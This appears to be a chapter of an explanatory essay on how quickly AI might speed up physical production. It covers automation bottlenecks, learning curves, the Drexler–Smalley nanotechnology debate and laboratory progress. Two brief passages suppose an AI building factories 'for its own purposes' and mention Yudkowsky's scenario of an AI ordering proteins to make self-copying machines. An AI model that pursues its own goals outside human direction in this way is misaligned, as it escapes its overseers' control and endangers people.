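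Some tasks may be impossible to automate. Jones and Tonetti find that growth would have been much slower if people had stopped automating new tasks, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Binder replies that people who lose their jobs to automation can move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, and each task took the same amount of labour, moving everyone into that task would allow output to grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. This helps when the remaining task needs more workers, but not when it needs a rare skill or consists of waiting, for example for concrete to set.

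Industry-wide averages can also miss shortages of particular products. Binder's tables treat semiconductors as one industry with a small share of all capital, so expanding it looks affordable. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the most advanced chips come from a very complex supply chain with long waits, which extra money might not expand fast enough. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print these chips. Binder replied that an economy could make up for long waits by starting with more capacity, but he acknowledged that he hadn't looked at chips in detail.

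Another reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Consumers probably wouldn't, but governments in an arms race might want as many drones as they could get, and an AI building factories for its own purposes wouldn't need customers.

Laws could slow all of this down, and Binder's fastest scenarios leave out permits. A company that applies for a permit before it buys any steel ties up little money while it waits, so a refusal matters more than a delay. Binder expects some country to permit the factories, because a country that started two years before its rivals and doubled its output every year would produce four times as much as they did. That argument is weaker for supply chains that cross many borders, since a country that welcomed robot factories would still need the Dutch machines.

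Economists who study full automation mostly agree with Binder about the direction of its effect on growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research, while automating research alone might not. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that we shouldn't be confident of it. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do physical jobs such as plumbing.

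### Whether making more makes things cheaper

If robots get cheaper to make, the same factories can produce more of them, and growth speeds up. Products usually do get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described this in 1936, and the usual formula for the cost of the nth unit is

c × n^(−b),

where c is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast people learn. This is a learning curve. With b = 1/3, each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the cost by 21%, so three doublings halve it.

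Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs in different industries. Most lie between one and ten, with about three for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five for robots. Suppose it takes three, and that robots start out doubling every year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, the next three take nine months, and so on. In this calculation the number of robots becomes infinite within six years, so something must stop the process first. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for the limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, although robot production also requires making computer chips.

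A learning curve doesn't prove that experience causes the savings. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs can cause higher production. Costs might also have fallen because materials and methods improved elsewhere.

The Second World War provides a natural experiment on why costs fall, because the American military ordered tanks and aircraft according to the needs of the war, whether or not they were getting cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) collected an unusually large set of data on this production for *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*. In most industries, experience grows steadily over time, which makes the effects of experience and time hard to separate. Wartime production rose and then fell, so they could separate the two, as a summary from INET Oxford explains. They found that experience and outside progress each accounted for about half of the fall in costs.

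If that also holds for robots, experience alone would need six doublings instead of three to halve the cost, and the six years in the example would become twelve. Outside progress wouldn't contribute much if it continued at today's pace, because the doublings would soon come too fast for it to keep up. But AI might also be doing that outside research, which could speed it up. Wartime factories also saved money by getting workers to turn up for their shifts, a saving that isn't available with robots.

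The data in these curves all come from human engineers. In a discussion of the Forethought essay, a reader suggested that a superintelligence would need fewer doublings to halve a cost. Davidson replied that a smarter mind might learn, say, ten times as much from each unit it builds, but that this would be a one-time gain. With b = 1/3, learning ten times as much would divide the cost of every later robot by about 2.2, and costs would then fall at the same rate as before.

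The reader then compared modern engineers, who can calculate how strong a rope bridge must be and build one that holds the first time, with ancient builders, who might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson accepted that better methods could multiply learning by something like 10,000, which would make robots about 22 times cheaper in the same formula. He also allowed that the gain might arrive gradually and look like a steeper curve. They were arguing about how far thought can replace trial and error, and we can't tell from the wartime data, because the engineers on every production line were human.

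### Building with single molecules

Forethought's third stage is nanotechnology, and Cotra thinks very advanced AI might skip the robots and go straight to tiny self-copying machines. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in a 1981 paper and in his books *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the exact spot where it should bond. The machines would build stiff, diamond-like parts this way, including the parts for more such machines.

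Drexler expected molecular machines to be fast because smaller parts can move back and forth more often. An arm of length L whose tip travels at speed v makes about v/L movements a second. At a metre a second, a one-metre arm makes about one movement a second, and a 100-nanometre arm makes about ten million. Drexler calculated that a mature system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

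Molecular manufacturing would need an enormous number of robotic arms. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so a single arm placing one atom a second would take more than a million billion years to assemble it. The technology therefore depends almost entirely on machines that can make more machines.

Heat makes small objects shake, so an arm has to be stiff to hit its target. If its stiffness is s newtons per metre, its tip typically wanders by

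√(kT/s),

where kT, the energy scale of random motion, is about 4.1 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. With a stiffness of 10, the tip wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the 0.15 nanometres between bonded carbon atoms in diamond. With a stiffness of 0.1, more like something built from soft biological molecules, it wanders by 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom. Heat therefore doesn't rule out Drexler's machines, but it makes it hard to build the first stiff one with soft tools.

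### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never work. He thought a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction, and that there isn't room for that many fingers. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom being moved might stick to them and not come off.

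Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. His machines would hold one end of a molecule and let ordinary chemical forces drive the reaction at the other end. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells by joining molecules in a set order without gripping each atom.

Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley focused on the comparison with biology. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or crystalline silicon. If Drexler's machines didn't use enzymes, he argued, they would need another way to guide molecules through a reaction, since pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong product. Drexler replied that the machinery would guide reactions by controlling the molecules' positions, and would use no liquid.

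Smalley went too far in saying that this was impossible. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry solvents, and his point about fingers didn't apply to Drexler's design. He had a better point when he asked how anyone would find reactions that work reliably. Drexler and others could simulate some of them, but only approximately, and nobody had carried out the long series of reactions needed to build even one part.

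In 2006 a committee of the American National Research Council reviewed the dispute for Congress. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might become, or which line of research would lead to them, and recommended experiments.

### What laboratories have built

Yudkowsky's scheme of ordering proteins by email would be a short route from today's laboratories to Drexler's machines, because the proteins would form a crude factory that builds better factories. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, the end product is "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air.

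In 2023 titotal, the physicist who criticized Yudkowsky's falling apple example, looked into how much of this anyone had made. The name "diamondoid bacteria" seemed to come from Yudkowsky. The published work on building diamond piece by piece was mostly simulation by a small group of enthusiasts. Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham had won a grant in 2008 to try it with a scanning probe microscope, whose tip is sharp enough to push single atoms around, but the project didn't produce the simulated diamond structures. titotal concluded that such machines were very unlikely to appear soon without a huge amount of experimental work.

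Laboratories have had more success with simpler reactions. In 2025 researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, published *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. They fixed specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and repeatedly used them to pull single hydrogen atoms off the tip of a microscope probe. This is chemistry by position, as Drexler proposed, and removing hydrogen is one of the steps his methods need. Making a useful part would also require adding carbon atoms, thousands of times without a mistake.

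The route through proteins has moved faster. David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed protein axles that fit inside protein rings in 2022, and in 2025 it reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction. Anthropic's tests showed that AI systems can also design proteins that bind to a chosen target, but this is still far from designing proteins that build things.

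Artificial molecular machines that build things have been very slow. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester made one that joins amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds more than ten a second.

### Possible and soon

Bacteria show that molecular machines can copy themselves, and nothing in physics seems to rule out stiffer ones, so some form of nanotechnology is very likely possible. We can infer little from this about how many rounds of testing it would take to get from today's proteins to a working factory. Bacteria are a poor guide to that number because they evolved through billions of years of trial and error.

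Suppose the route takes five generations of machines, each of which builds the next. The generations have to be developed in order, because nobody can test the third before the second works. If each generation needs four rounds of tests and each round takes two weeks, the project takes 40 weeks. If each needs 20 rounds, it takes almost four years. An AI that got everything right the first time would finish in ten weeks. But if each generation had a 50% chance of working the first time, the chance that all five would do so is about 3%.

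Yudkowsky's scenario needs something close to the ten weeks. A superintelligence might manage that if it found good enough approximations for how large molecules behave in water and on surfaces, but nobody knows whether such approximations exist. The right number of generations is also unknown, so the figures above only show what the answer depends on.

### Putting dates on named technologies

Epoch AI proposed doing this kind of calculation for one technology at a time, to estimate how long each would take to develop. Researchers could assume, for example, that each AI worker matches a human remote worker and runs on one high-end chip, and see how the estimate changes if the workers think a hundred times faster. For nanotechnology, they would have to list the generations of machines and say what each test needs to show.

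Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Binder's work on energy. He designed a solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double within weeks. Its panels are thin plastic films that need to last only a year, so they take far less energy to make than ordinary ones. The design is a better argument than a comparison with fruit flies because critics can check each part. For instance, the batteries rely on a catalyst that has to last a year, but laboratories have run it for only hundreds of hours, so somebody would have to test it for longer or find a substitute. The estimate covers only energy, and chips or robots might take longer to double.

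Exploratory engineering has had some successes. Besides Tsiolkovsky's rockets, Epoch AI cites the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed in 1945 that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and television around the world. The first satellite in such an orbit went up 19 years later. Clarke was right about the physics but expected the satellites to have crews, partly because someone would have to replace burned-out radio valves. The transistor, invented in 1947, made the crews unnecessary. A design on paper can therefore make a technology look harder than it turns out to be, because its author can only use parts already known.

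It can also make a technology look easier. In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would scoop up hydrogen from space and burn it in a fusion reactor, so that it would never run out of fuel. Later calculations suggested that the scoop would probably slow the ship down more than the engine could speed it up.

Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to illustrate its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures. People remember Clarke because the satellites flew, while most designs that led nowhere are hard to find. Tracing what happened to every such proposal in the engineering journals of a single year, say 1960, would give a fairer record.
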